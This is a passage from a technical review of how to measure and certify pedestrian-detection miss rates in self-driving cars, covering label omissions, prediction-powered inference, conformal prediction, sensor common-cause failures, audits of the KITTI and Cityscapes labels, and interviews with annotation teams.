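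A better plan is to label one frame each of 30,000 different people. The million unlabelled frames contain about five million appearances, or roughly 167,000 people at 30 frames each, which is more than enough. Any particular group has far fewer people. If 1 per cent of the people wear dark clothing at night, there are about 1,700 of them, and labelling one frame of each would support a claim of only about 1 in 550 for that group.

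People recorded on the same drive also share the street, the weather and the state of the lens. The validation set of *4DLidarOpen*, for example, has only 58 scenarios. If a hazard affects whole scenarios, a detector's success on all 58 shows only that such scenarios make up less than about 5 per cent of driving.

### Misses that the reference labels hide

The discussion so far has assumed that the reference labels are correct. Suppose instead that a test recording contains 10,000 pedestrians and the annotators omit 200 of them, mostly people in deep shadow. The detector misses 98 of the 9,800 labelled pedestrians, and the developer reports a miss rate of 1.0 per cent. The detector also misses 100 of the 200 unlabelled pedestrians, but the developer does not count these misses because those people have no labels. The true miss rate is 198 in 10,000, or 1.98 per cent.

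In general, if annotators omit a share o of pedestrians and the detector misses a share q of those omitted, the true miss rate is (1 − o) times the measured rate, plus o times q. If annotators omitted people at random, q would equal the measured rate, and so would the true rate. In the example q is 50 per cent, because people whom annotators overlook are often also hard for a network to detect. If the detector missed all 200 omitted pedestrians, the true rate would be 2.98 per cent.

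A larger test does not help, because a million pedestrians labelled in the same way would still give 1.0 per cent, only more precisely. This matters most for claims of very low miss rates. Even a detector with no measured misses could have a true miss rate as high as o, so a developer who claims a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 must show either that annotators omit fewer than 1 in 10,000 people or that the detector finds most of those they omit.

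One way to estimate how many pedestrians the labels miss is to have two people label the same frames separately. If each marks 9,800 pedestrians and 9,604 of these are the same, the estimated total is 9,800 × 9,800 / 9,604, or 10,000. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. It only works if the two annotators make independent mistakes, and both find people in deep shadow hard to see. If there are 10,000 pedestrians but the annotators agree on 9,750, the formula gives about 9,850. That is the number they marked between them, so the estimate leaves out the 150 that neither marked. A thermal camera would probably be a better second check than another person looking at the same dark image.

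Labels can also mark things that aren't pedestrians, such as a figure on a poster. If 1 in 1,000 reference labels is wrong in this way, a detector that correctly ignores them all will score a miss rate of at least 1 in 1,000. Engineers usually catch these errors because they look closely at every miss. But they never review the people whom both the annotator and the detector overlooked, since those aren't reported as misses. So a developer who investigates only the reported misses corrects label errors that raise the measured miss rate but leaves those that lower it.

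### Correcting a model's verdicts with human ones

The developer could also have a second model check the detector, such as a large one that is too slow to run in the car. It could go through the million unlabelled frames in days, but some of its verdicts would be wrong. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small number of human verdicts to measure the second model's error and correct the total.

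Let Y be 1 if a person finds that the detector missed someone in a frame and 0 otherwise, and let F be the checking model's verdict on the same question. People judge n frames chosen at random, and the model judges those as well as N others. The estimated share of frames with a miss is

(average of F over the N frames) + (average of Y − F over the n frames).

The first average may be badly biased, but the second estimates that bias and cancels it. If the human verdicts are right, the estimate is correct on average, however poor the model is. Its variance is Var(F)/N + Var(Y − F)/n. When N is in the hundreds of thousands, the first term almost vanishes, and the remaining variance depends on how often the model and the people disagree. *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) found that confidence intervals from this method contained the true value as often as they should, while intervals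 that treated the predictions as real data did not.

A tuned version multiplies F by a weight λ in both averages, so the developer can rely less on a weak model. According to *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ. With the best λ and a very large N, its variance is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y)/n, where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic verdicts. Each human verdict is then worth 1/(1 − ρ²) human verdicts used without the model. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that no other unbiased method does better for yes-or-no verdicts on randomly chosen examples.

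Suppose the detector misses someone in 5 per cent of frames, and a checking model flags 90 per cent of these frames and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the others. With 2,000 human-checked frames alone, the developer could estimate the miss rate to within about one percentage point either way. Adding the model's output on a million frames narrows this margin to about 0.4 points. The correlation between the model's flags and the actual misses is 0.90, so the 2,000 frames give about as precise an estimate as 10,000 human-checked frames would without the model.

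If the checking model shares the detector's blind spots and notices only 10 per cent of the frames with a miss, the correlation falls to 0.21, and the 2,000 human-labelled frames give about as much precision as 2,090 would without the model. Without tuning, the estimate would be slightly less precise than if the model were ignored. The corrected estimate is still valid, but nearly all the information in it comes from people. Yet the model agrees with the human verdict in 95 per cent of frames, which a developer might take for a good sign. The model's uncorrected count would put the share of frames with a miss at 1 per cent, when the true share is 5 per cent. Dorner and colleagues prove a more general version of this result, in which agreement can be arbitrarily close to perfect while the gain from using the model is zero.

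Even a good checking model helps little once misses are rare. If the detector misses someone in only 1 frame in 10,000, the model that notices 90 per cent of misses raises more than fifty false alarms for every real miss. The correlation drops to 0.13, and the 2,000 human-checked frames give only as much information as about 2,030 would without the model. On average, those 2,000 frames would contain 0.2 real misses. The method is therefore useful for comparing mediocre detectors, but it adds almost nothing at the miss rates a safety case would probably need, unless the model's false alarms are as rare as the misses.

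Dorner and colleagues also show that if the checking model is no more accurate than the model it checks, the gain cannot exceed a factor of two. If its error rate is a fraction ε of the other model's, the limit is 2/ε. In their experiments, language models judged other language models and the gain mostly stayed below two, but the theorem applies to any yes-or-no score. A checking model for driving can be more accurate than the detector because it can use later frames, in which the pedestrian is closer, though this advantage shrinks as the detector improves.

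Choosing λ also requires labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the earlier guarantee that tuning never hurts holds only as the number of labels becomes large. For normally distributed data with n labels, the tuned method beats labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.24 for 20 labels and 0.02 for 2,000. In their experiments on protein data, intervals that used the same 20 labels to choose λ and to make the estimate contained the true value only 87 per cent of the time. They recommend splitting the labels in half, choosing λ on one half and estimating on the other, then swapping the halves and averaging the two estimates.

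NVIDIA has tried the same idea on whole cars. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) supplemented real drives with simulated ones. To measure how close a car came to other vehicles at intersections, they paired 138 real events with simulated copies and added 781 simulation-only events. The result was as precise as 807 real events would have been. The simulated and real distances had a correlation of 0.995. With a walking robot, the correlation was only 0.07, and the simulations did not reduce the number of real runs needed until the researchers trained a network to predict the real result from the simulated one.

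*X4Val* (2026) extends the approach to a country where a developer has done little testing. Its example is Germany, where it tries to estimate how far a planner's path has strayed after three seconds. It uses a description of each scene that a foundation model computes from the front camera image.

Both projects estimate averages. Luo and colleagues say that average performance may not capture safety and that testing worst cases and known failure modes is also critical. For example, a car can keep a large average distance from other vehicles and still occasionally hit one.

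### Choosing which frames to label

The hypothetical developer can also estimate the miss rate more precisely from the same number of labels by using stratified testing. It divides the recordings into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by how common each group is. Suppose that 1 per cent of pedestrians appear on rainy nights, and that the detector misses 20 per cent of them but only 0.1 per cent of the rest. A random sample of 10,000 pedestrians would include about 100 from rainy nights. The most efficient stratified sample of the same size would include about 1,130, and would estimate the overall miss rate as precisely as a random sample of 24,000.

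The larger benefit is probably a more precise estimate of the miss rate on rainy nights. The developer knows that rate to within about eight percentage points with 100 pedestrians, and to within a little over two with 1,130.

It is safer to define groups by facts that don't depend on detecting anyone. For example, the car's clock and wiper records identify rainy nights without using the perception system. Grouping pedestrians by dark clothing is harder, because a model that sorts them by clothing leaves out those it fails to recognise, as does a model that searches for wheelchair users.

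Active testing gives each frame its own chance of selection, which is higher where a model predicts an error. Each selected frame is then weighted by the inverse of that chance. The estimate is unbiased as long as every frame has some chance of selection, but it can be very unstable. If a frame has a 1 in 1,000 chance because the model predicted that an error was unlikely, and an annotator finds a missed pedestrian in it, that miss counts as 1,000 misses. Most samples will contain no such frame and will underestimate the detector's error rate. A sensible developer therefore sets a minimum chance of selection that is not too small, and gives up some efficiency.

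Industry test sets often overrepresent difficult scenes, with no record of how likely each scene was to be selected. Luo and colleagues list this as a limitation of their analysis, which assumes random samples, and suggest correcting for it with weights. A developer can calculate these weights only if it recorded the selection rule. Dorner and colleagues found that combining stratified testing with prediction-powered inference rarely beat ordinary stratified testing by more than a factor of two when the judge was weaker than the model under test.

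### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction uses labels to set a margin for a detector's errors, whereas the methods above measure how often the detector is wrong. Suppose the detector estimates each pedestrian's distance. The developer takes a calibration set of n labelled pedestrians from outside the training data and sorts the detector's errors on them from smallest to largest. To cover a share 1 − α of future cases, the developer uses the error at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the margin. If that error is 1.5 metres and the detector puts a pedestrian 20 metres away, the planner allows for any distance from 18.5 to 21.5 metres.

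The margin is guaranteed to be wide enough with probability at least 1 − α. If the next pedestrian is exchangeable with those in the calibration set, meaning that their order carries no information, her error is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The chance that it ranks above the chosen position is therefore at most α. The proof does not depend on how the network works or how the developer trained it, which makes the method attractive for networks trained on automatic labels.

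The calibration labels, however, must be accurate, and 99.9 per cent coverage requires at least 999 of them. This is the smallest n for which the position (n + 1) × 0.999 does not exceed n. At that size, the margin is the largest error in the set. With 998 examples, the position is past the end of the list, so no finite margin can guarantee the coverage.

When the detector misses a pedestrian, the planner has no distance estimate to add a margin to. To control misses, the developer can instead calibrate the confidence threshold above which the car treats a detection as real. With 999 labelled pedestrians and a target of 99.9 per cent, the threshold has to be the lowest confidence that the detector gave to any of them. If it gave one of them no confidence at all, the threshold is zero. The guarantee would still hold, but the car would be unusable because it would brake for every faint pattern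 in the image.

The 99.9 per cent is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. The developer has only one, which may by chance contain unusually few large errors. The chance that 999 pedestrians include none of the worst 0.3 per cent of errors is 0.997^999, or about 5 per cent. So about one calibration set in twenty gives a margin that fails more than three times in a thousand, which agrees with the 3/n bound.

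The coverage guarantee is also an average over scenes. If 1 per cent of pedestrians wear dark clothing at night, the margin can fail for a tenth of them and no one else, and coverage will still be 99.9 per cent. The developer can calibrate separately for this group, but needs 999 labelled examples from it to guarantee 99.9 per cent coverage. With 200, the highest coverage the developer can guarantee is 200/201, or 99.5 per cent.

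Errors in the calibration labels can make the margin too wide or too narrow. Random errors make the detector look less accurate than it is, so the margin usually comes out too wide, which reduces comfort more than safety. High targets are extremely sensitive to these errors, because a single poster labelled as a pedestrian among the 999 could set the confidence threshold for the whole system. If the annotators instead left out the pedestrians the detector finds hardest, the threshold comes out too strict and the car ignores more pedestrians than the guarantee allows. Systematic position errors are also dangerous if the network has learned them. A detector that places fast-moving vehicles two metres from their true position will appear perfectly accurate against labels with the same offset, and the margin will be far too small.

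Distribution shift breaks the assumption the proof depends on. If a share s of the people the car meets are of a kind missing from the calibration set, the guaranteed coverage falls to (1 − s) × 99.9 per cent. If electric scooters arrive after calibration and their riders come to make up 2 per cent of the people on the road, coverage could fall to 97.9 per cent, which means 21 times as many failures as the developer promised.

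### Two sensors and a common cause

Developers often respond to concerns about missed pedestrians by pointing to a second sensor. If a camera system and a lidar system each miss 1 pedestrian in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian 1 time in a million. Showing this directly would take three million independent pedestrians, which is not feasible, so developers are tempted to rely on multiplying the two rates.

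Even a small dependence between the camera and lidar systems' misses can greatly raise the joint miss rate. If each system has a miss rate of 1 in 1,000 and the misses are independent, the joint rate is one in a million. Suppose instead that 5 per cent of each system's misses come from a cause that affects both, such as heavy spray. The joint rate is then 0.05 × 1/1,000, or 1 in 20,000, which is about fifty times higher, and the independent misses add almost nothing to this. Even a common-cause share of 0.1 per cent would double the joint rate to about two in a million. The joint rate therefore depends on how often the lidar system fails when the camera system has already failed, which may be only weakly related to how often it fails on an ordinary day.

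The developer can measure this by collecting pedestrians that the camera system missed and counting how many the lidar system also missed. If the lidar system finds all of the first 60, it probably misses less than 3/60, or 5 per cent, of the pedestrians that the camera system misses. With a camera miss rate of 1 in 1,000, both systems would then probably miss the same pedestrian at most 1 time in 20,000. But collecting 60 camera misses takes about 60,000 labelled pedestrians, and testing both systems on all 60,000 without a joint miss would give the same bound of 3/60,000, so the method saves no labels in this case.

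Shared automatic labels can give camera and lidar systems a common cause of failure unrelated to the physics of the sensors. Suppose a developer labels its recordings with a model that uses only camera images, copies the boxes into the lidar data, and trains both systems on them. Cameras work poorly in the dark, so the model misses a person in black clothing at night. Lidar works well in the dark and records the person as a clear cluster of points, but the training data labels those points as background. If such people are 1 pedestrian in 10,000 and both systems learn to ignore them, the joint miss rate is at least 1 in 10,000, a hundred times the figure for independent sensors.

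Networks for two sensors trained on the same labels are most likely to miss the same objects when the labeller's omissions are systematic rather than random. Even then, a network doesn't always inherit its labeller's gaps, so shared labels are a reason to check for a common cause but don't prove there is one. The check needs reference labels from another source, or the two sensors will look independent even if they share the labeller's gaps. Using separate human labels for each sensor's training data would weaken the link between their errors. So would adding a second system that doesn't learn from labels, such as a rule that brakes for any solid object in the lane.

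### Test mileage and what a miss means

The same arithmetic applied to whole cars gives the best-known result in this field. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people than human drivers do. The US rate was then about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, which the cars would have to drive without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years. Showing that cars meet the EU's indicative figure of one death in ten million hours would similarly take 30 million hours without a death. A substantial change to the software would weaken the claim.

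Safety claims about less severe events need fewer miles of driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated 3.9 million miles for injuries and 1.6 million for police-reported crashes, and large fleets have already driven far more than that. But a car could have few minor crashes and still be unusually likely to kill someone, for example if it drives cautiously in traffic but fails to detect people lying in the road.

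Developers of perception systems can reasonably reply that missing a pedestrian in one frame is usually harmless, because the car detects the person again a moment later or was never going to hit them. Such misses are far more common than deaths, so a test can measure them with far less driving. On this view, perception tests avoid the mileage problem altogether.

The reply is right about the cost of testing, but the developer must still estimate how often misses lead to crashes, and that depends heavily on how misses cluster. Suppose the detector runs ten times a second and misses a given pedestrian in 1 per cent of frames. If frames were independent, the chance of missing her for a whole second would be 0.01^10, which is effectively zero. If each miss instead had a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another in the next frame, the chance would be 0.01 × 0.9^9, or about 1 in 260. At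 50 kilometres per hour the car travels almost 14 metres in that second. Both detectors have the same miss rate per frame, so a safety claim also needs to report how long misses last and how far from the car they happen. Each person then counts as one example, however many frames she appears in, and a claim of 1 in 10,000 again requires at least 30,000 people.

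## Audits of driving datasets and interviews with annotation teams

To correct a measured miss rate, a developer needs to know what share of pedestrians the annotators omitted and how often the detector misses those same people. The best evidence on both comes from audits, in which people recheck an existing dataset's labels. Several audits cover Cityscapes and KITTI, an older collection of German street images that researchers still use to test detectors.

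### How many objects the labels leave out

Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, rechecked the pedestrians in 1,497 KITTI images, which had 896 pedestrian labels. They searched each image in two ways. In one, three people drew boxes around anyone not yet marked. In the other, three people first marked such figures with a dot, then drew the boxes. For every box, 11 people answered whether it contained a real human, and 11 answered what that person was doing, because people who sit or ride don't count as pedestrians in KITTI. Boxes with a lot of disagreement went to 11 more people per question.

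KITTI's original annotators left out 228 pedestrians, or one for every four they labelled. Another 156 pedestrians had badly fitting boxes. These counts exclude figures less than 25 pixels tall and areas that the dataset's makers had marked as containing unlabelled objects. Of the missing pedestrians, 42 were people at least 40 pixels tall whom annotators had clearly recognised.

With no size limit and no excluded areas, 683 pedestrians were missing, and 526 of them were less than 40 pixels tall. Pedestrians that small can still be close enough to matter. KITTI's camera has a focal length of about 720 pixels, so a person 1.7 metres tall appears 40 pixels high at about 31 metres. A car at 50 kilometres per hour covers that distance in a little over two seconds.

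*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) relabelled seven object classes in all 7,481 KITTI training images and eight in the 500 Cityscapes validation images. Experts then counted every visible object in 600 of the KITTI images and all 500 Cityscapes images. The original labels lacked 41.5 per cent of the objects in KITTI and 11.1 per cent of those in Cityscapes. The KITTI figure partly reflects a labelling choice, since it includes areas that KITTI's makers deliberately left unlabelled. Among clearly recognisable objects at least 40 pixels tall, the number missing equalled 2.4 per cent of the original number of labels in KITTI and 3.6 per cent in Cityscapes. By the same count, 5.5 per cent of KITTI's labels had badly placed boxes and 1.2 per cent had the wrong class.

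Even deliberate omissions from the labels can distort a test. RT-DETR, a detector trained on KITTI's original labels, scored 78.5 out of 100 against those labels and 27.3 against the new ones. Grounding DINO, a general-purpose model that detects objects a user names, rose from 29.2 to 39.4 with the new labels. Penquitt and colleagues describe the rankings as largely stable across their datasets, but on KITTI Grounding DINO moved from fourth place out of six to first. The detectors trained on KITTI had probably learned to ignore the kinds of objects its annotators left unlabeled.

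Commercial labelling firms also miss objects. Kang, Arechiga and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions*, checked 46 scenes from a public dataset by the ride-hailing company Lyft, which a leading vendor had labelled. They found errors in 32 of the scenes, and there were too many errors to count individually. Some of the unlabelled vehicles were moving and within 20 metres of the car.

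### Ranking labels by how much a model disagrees

The full procedure in the KITTI pedestrian audit took almost four minutes of human work per box. Because checking everything takes so much work, most auditors use a model to select what people review.

Schubert, Kahl and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Label Errors in Object Detection Datasets by Loss Inspection*, describe a method for finding label errors. They train a detector on part of a dataset and run it on the rest. Wherever the detector or a label indicates an object, they calculate the loss, the penalty that training would apply if the labels were right. They rank these places by loss, and people review those with the highest.

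The penalty for whether an object is present is −ln p, where p is the probability that the detector assigned to the labelled answer. Suppose an annotator omitted a pedestrian, and the detector assigns a 95 per cent probability to her being there. Without a label, her position counts as background, which the detector gives a probability of only 5 per cent, so the penalty is −ln 0.05, or about 3. For a piece of empty road that the detector classes as background with 99 per cent probability, the penalty is about 0.01, so the omitted pedestrian ranks far higher. The full score also includes penalties for the object's class and the position and size of its box, so other kinds of error rank higher too.

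Schubert and colleagues reviewed the top 200 entries on the list for each of several datasets. In 1,402 KITTI images, they found 96 label errors. Of these, 75 marked an object that wasn't visible, such as a car that kept its box for several frames after passing behind a bus. Another 17 boxes were in the wrong place and four had the wrong class. They found no unlabeled objects. In BDD100K, an American driving dataset, they found 34 errors, including 26 wrong classes and two unlabeled objects.

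Penquitt and colleagues later found their 228 missing pedestrians in a similar number of KITTI images, so the absence of missing objects from the top 200 did not show that few were missing. Entries with larger penalties had filled the list. If the detector gives a labelled object a probability of 1 in 1,000, the penalty is 6.9, more than twice that of the omitted pedestrian. A probability that low can mean that the label is wrong, but also that the detector failed to recognise a real object. On two datasets of everyday photographs, the top 200 lists contained one missing object between them. When Schubert and colleagues restricted the lists to places that no label overlapped, they found 125 missing objects in one dataset and 175 in the other. An auditor therefore has to search for each kind of error separately.

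The same idea works for segmentation. *Estimating label quality and errors in semantic segmentation data via any model* (2023) identifies Cityscapes images in which annotators left the road, the pavement or a car unlabelled.

Kang and colleagues also look for missing labels by comparing successive lidar frames. If a model detects something of plausible size and speed across several frames, and no annotator drew a box there, the annotators probably missed an object. Their software, Fixy, learns from existing labels which sizes and speeds are plausible. The researchers checked one 15-second scene exhaustively and found 24 unlabelled objects. Fixy's top ten suggestions for each class included 18 of them. In another case, Fixy found a motorcycle that both the labelling vendor and the company's own auditors had missed. It was close to the car, but other vehicles hid it for all but a moment.

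Researchers often test methods for finding label errors on errors they created. Rottmann and Reese deleted labels from Cityscapes for *Automated Detection of Label Errors in Semantic Segmentation Datasets via Deep Learning* (2022), and the method in *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) learns from errors that its designers insert. But deleting labels at random removes easy objects as often as hard ones, while annotators mostly omit hard ones. When Penquitt and colleagues tried several methods on real errors, ranking by loss found only 25 per cent of those in KITTI, and nearly four in five of its suggestions were false alarms. Ranking unmatched detections by the detector's confidence found 62 per cent, with fewer than half its suggestions wrong, but it used a different detector, so the comparison isn't entirely fair.

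### Errors that annotators and models share

All these methods rely on disagreement between the annotator and the model, so they cannot find a pedestrian whom both missed. If the detector assigns a 2 per cent probability to an unlabelled pedestrian in dark clothing, the penalty for her missing label is −ln 0.98, or about 0.02. She therefore ranks among the patches of empty road near the bottom of the list, which reviewers never reach.

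In one comparison from the KITTI pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues had 330 pedestrians whose original labels were missing or badly placed. Even at its lowest confidence threshold, a detector called YOLOX proposed boxes for only 186 of them. Another, Cascade R-CNN, proposed boxes for 260. Reviewers who looked only at these proposals could not have found the rest. With no minimum size, the proposals missed up to 66 per cent of the label errors.

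From these numbers, q, the share of omitted pedestrians that the detector also misses, is roughly 44 per cent for YOLOX and 21 per cent for Cascade R-CNN. It would be higher at the confidence thresholds that a car could use. These estimates are crude because about a third of the 330 pedestrians had a badly placed label rather than none. Still, both values are far above any miss rate that a safety case could accept, and a developer who assumes that omissions are harmless would need evidence.

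The overlap is probably larger when the model was trained on the faulty labels. Schubert and colleagues altered a fifth of the labels in BDD100K at random and tried to find the altered ones. Their method scored 57 out of 100 with a detector trained on the original labels, and 36 with a detector trained on altered labels. Random errors like these are easier to find than systematic ones. The proof that wrong labels have a higher loss than correct ones also assumes random errors. A detector that has learned its annotators' systematic omissions will have a low loss on them. A second model is more useful if it was trained on different labels or uses a different sensor.

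### Where annotators disagree

Some of the pedestrians missing from KITTI's labels are people whom annotators could not agree on. Penquitt and colleagues scored each box by multiplying the share of annotators who saw a real human by the share who said that person was standing or walking. If 10 of 11 annotators see a human and 8 of 11 say she is standing or walking, the score is 0.66.

All 228 missing pedestrians scored at least 0.5, but only 97 scored at least 0.8, so the annotators had some doubt about more than half of them. For the 156 badly fitting boxes, that share was less than a third. A dataset's omission rate therefore depends heavily on how sure the annotators must be before a figure counts as a pedestrian.

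Even 11 answers leave a lot of uncertainty. If six out of 11 annotators see a pedestrian, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of all annotators who would agree runs from about 28 to 79 per cent. If only one person had labelled the frame, the reference label would be that person's answer, with no sign that others might disagree.

A score of 0.5 means that annotators disagreed about whether the image shows a pedestrian. Often the image doesn't contain enough information to tell, but a later frame or a lidar scan can supply it. Other disagreements are about definitions, such as whether someone on a scooter is a pedestrian, and need a written rule. Asking more people to label the same image measures the disagreement more precisely but doesn't resolve it.

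Doubtful cases can greatly change a test result. Suppose a test contains 1,000 clear pedestrians, of whom the detector misses five, and 100 doubtful ones, of whom it misses 40. The miss rate is 0.5 per cent without the doubtful cases and 4.1 per cent with them. The developer should report both rates. If it needs a single rate for a safety claim, it should cautiously count the doubtful cases as pedestrians unless better data shows otherwise.

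### Human and automatic errors

None of these audits compared human and automatic labels on the same frames, so the evidence on how their errors differ is indirect. A second annotator will usually catch the first one's random errors but may well repeat systematic ones, such as overlooking small or half-hidden objects or following the same faulty instruction.

A model's errors are mostly systematic. It usually gives the same answer when it labels the same frame again, so labelling everything twice, which works well against human slips, doesn't help with a single model. Some errors do look random, such as a box that flickers on and off between frames, and simple rules about time can catch those. The model's confidence is a weaker guide. In five Lyft scenes, Kang and colleagues first set aside the errors that simple rules could find. Of Fixy's top ten suggestions, 82 per cent were real model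 errors, compared with 42 per cent when the researchers picked detections that the model was unsure about. The model was up to 95 per cent confident in some of its mistakes.

Having people check automatic labels combines the two kinds of error. Annotators tend to accept what they are shown. In the 2026 relabelling of Cityscapes, they chose the suggested class about six percentage points more often when they saw the suggestion. The difference was 17 points for kitchen objects in a collection of everyday photographs, but there was none in KITTI. Omissions are probably harder to catch than wrong classes, since an annotator who goes from one suggested box to the next has no reason to stop where the model drew nothing. An automatic label that a human has approved is therefore not an independent reference label.

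### What annotation teams report

Audits count errors but don't show why people make them. In *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development*, Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025) report on 19 interviews with 20 people who order, produce and use labels. The interviewees came from six companies and four research institutes in two European countries and the UK. The companies included a carmaker, several of its suppliers and an annotation firm. The researchers sorted about 1,050 passages from the transcripts into 18 types of error, grouped under completeness, accuracy and consistency.

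Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, examined the instructions that annotators receive. The two papers list the same participants, down to their years of experience, so they almost certainly draw on one set of interviews, and agreement between them should not count as independent confirmation.

The interviewees complained about instructions more than about careless annotators. Poor guidance was the most common complaint about accuracy, and ambiguous instructions were the most common about consistency. One person said annotators shouldn't have to read 140 pages of guidelines. Another said guidelines can't be concise and also cover every case. Both are probably right, in which case rewriting the guidelines won't solve the problem of rare cases. An interviewee at a supplier recalled using a list of classes that had no trams because it came from the United States.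 Another mentioned groups of objects, such as red cars, that annotators had consistently mislabelled.

The most common complaints about completeness were biased selection of recordings and the lack of a feedback loop. Without feedback, annotators repeat the same mistake from one batch to the next. Some annotators told an interviewee that they didn't know what the labels were for and could do better if they did. Other interviewees said that annotators had approved a tool's suggestions without checking them properly. Money and time also affect label quality. One team had cut its manual checks from 10 per cent of labels to 5 per cent, and an interviewee estimated that fixing errors caused by tight budgets cost three times as much as labelling properly at the start.

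Interviewees mostly recommend ordinary quality control. They say teams should try out the instructions on a small batch, send unclear cases to an expert, add the expert's answers to the instructions, and have several people label some of the same frames. They also want a record of which version of the instructions applied to each batch. Without that record, a rule on scooter riders that changed halfway through would look to an auditor like disagreement between annotators. Interviewees would use automatic labelling for routine work and keep people on rare and safety-critical cases.

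Interviews cannot show how common an error is in any dataset, or whether it makes a detector miss pedestrians. People can only report errors that someone noticed, and the number who mention a problem mostly reflects how visible and annoying it is. Saeeda and colleagues dropped problems that came up three times or fewer, which helped reduce 64 candidates to the final 18. This cutoff filters out one-off complaints but can also remove rare and dangerous problems. One topic it excluded was foundation models that overlook rare objects. Four practitioners later reviewed the list and found it useful as a checklist, but four people from the same industry are unlikely to notice everything it lacks.

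### Whether the recordings match the operational design domain

Correct labels don't make up for recordings that miss conditions the car will drive in. One interviewee said that most datasets show sunny weather and that models then struggle in rain or at night. Cityscapes, for example, excludes heavy rain and snow by design. Audits can have the same bias. Schubert and colleagues used only clear daytime images from BDD100K because they wanted the best possible labels for their experiments. Their error count therefore can't be applied to labels on night images, which are probably worse.

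A developer can check a dataset's coverage with a table. Each row is a combination of conditions in the operational design domain, such as a wet city street at night, and each column is a kind of road user. Each cell gives the number of different people recorded. Data from the car's clock, wipers and map show the conditions, but the kind of road user comes from labels, so the counts are least reliable for the groups that annotators and models tend to overlook.

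The counts in the table can be much smaller than the size of the dataset suggests. Suppose 1 per cent of the hypothetical developer's 10,000 hand-labelled frames come from rainy nights. Those 100 frames contain about 500 boxes, but if each person appears in 30 frames, they show only about 17 people. Even if every label were correct and the detector missed nobody, this would support only the claim that the miss rate on rainy nights is below about 1 in 6. The developer would have to record more rainy nights or exclude them from the domain.

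### What a label audit can certify

A list of errors that a model helped to find gives only a minimum count, because nobody knows how many errors are further down the list or absent from it. To estimate the omission rate, auditors have to draw frames at random and label every person in them again.

The result still depends on the quality of the second set of labels. In the 2026 relabelling, annotators searched each image repeatedly, yet experts found that the new labels still lacked 11.6 per cent of objects in KITTI and 3.8 per cent in Cityscapes. In the pedestrian audit, Penquitt and colleagues checked 200 images and estimated that their new labels omitted about 0.5 per cent of pedestrians. Those images probably contain a few hundred pedestrians, so the estimate rests on one or two omissions, and the true share could be around 2 per cent. Even 0.5 per cent is 50 times the omission rate that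 would normally be acceptable for a claimed miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

The hypothetical developer could begin its audit by recording who or what made each test label, which version of the instructions applied, and whether the annotator had seen a model's suggestion. It would then divide the test recordings into dry days, wet days, dry nights and wet nights, and draw random frames from each group until it had about 600 people per group. The frames would be far enough apart that nobody appears twice.

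New annotators would label these frames without seeing the existing labels or any model's output. They would have the lidar scan, the neighbouring frames and, at night, a thermal image. Several annotators would judge each figure, and the developer would report clear and doubtful cases separately. If the original labels omit none of the 600 people in a group, their omission rate for that group is probably below 0.5 per cent. At just under four minutes per person, the time the KITTI pedestrian audit took, checking the 2,400 people would take about 150 hours. Showing an omission rate below 1 in 10,000 would require finding no omissions among 30,000 people in each group, which would take about 1,900 hours per group. None of the relabelled datasets described above came close to that standard.

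The developer should also test the annotators on recordings of people it knows were there. It could record volunteers in dark clothing walking along a closed road at night and mix the frames into the normal labelling work. If annotators label all of 300 different volunteers, they probably omit fewer than 1 per cent of people in scenes like these. This is the only part of the audit where the correct answer doesn't come from someone looking at a recording, although volunteers on a closed road don't behave quite like ordinary pedestrians.

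The developer would run ranked searches last, to repair the labels. One search would be for missing people and another for misplaced boxes, using at least one model that had not been trained on the developer's labels. Each proposed correction needs several reviewers. In the KITTI pedestrian audit, the cheapest form of review, a single question put to 11 people, introduced several hundred new errors, and Penquitt and colleagues concluded that low-quality checking adds more errors than it removes. After the repairs, the developer has to draw a new random sample, because the omission rate from the first sample applies only to the unrepaired labels.

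## Controlled experiments on accuracy with few or noisy labels

Audits only count the errors in a dataset's labels, so researchers run controlled experiments to measure how those errors affect a detector. They take a dataset fully labelled by people, hide most of the labels or corrupt some of them, and train a detector on the result. They then test the detector against intact labels. The better experiments also compare it with a detector trained on the full set of original labels.

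Most of these experiments report average precision. Lowering the confidence required to count a detection lets the detector find more of the real objects but also produces more false alarms. Average precision is the share of detections that are correct, averaged over the range from finding few objects to finding all of them, on a scale from 0 to 100. A detection is correct only if its box overlaps the labelled box closely enough. For pedestrians in KITTI, the volume the two boxes share must be at least half of the volume they cover together. A car would probably brake for a pedestrian whose box is slightly off, but she would still count as missed in the score. These scores therefore don't measure how often a detector misses objects, though a fall in the score for one class is still a warning.

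### Teacher-student training

The usual way to exploit unlabelled frames is to train two copies of a detector, a teacher and a student. Kong and Kim (2025), in *Learning Adaptive Pseudo-Label Selection for Semi-Supervised 3D Object Detection*, describe four stages. First, the developer trains a detector on the hand-labelled frames and copies it. Second, the teacher processes an unlabelled frame, and software keeps the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold as pseudo-labels. Third, the student receives a heavily altered version of the same frame, and the training procedure adjusts it towards the pseudo-labels. It also keeps training on the hand-labelled frames. Fourth, the software moves each of the teacher's internal numbers slightly towards the student's:

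new teacher = ρ × old teacher + (1 − ρ) × student

If ρ is 0.999, about 37 per cent of the original teacher is left after 1,000 steps. The slow update smooths out the student's fluctuations. The last three stages then repeat until training ends.

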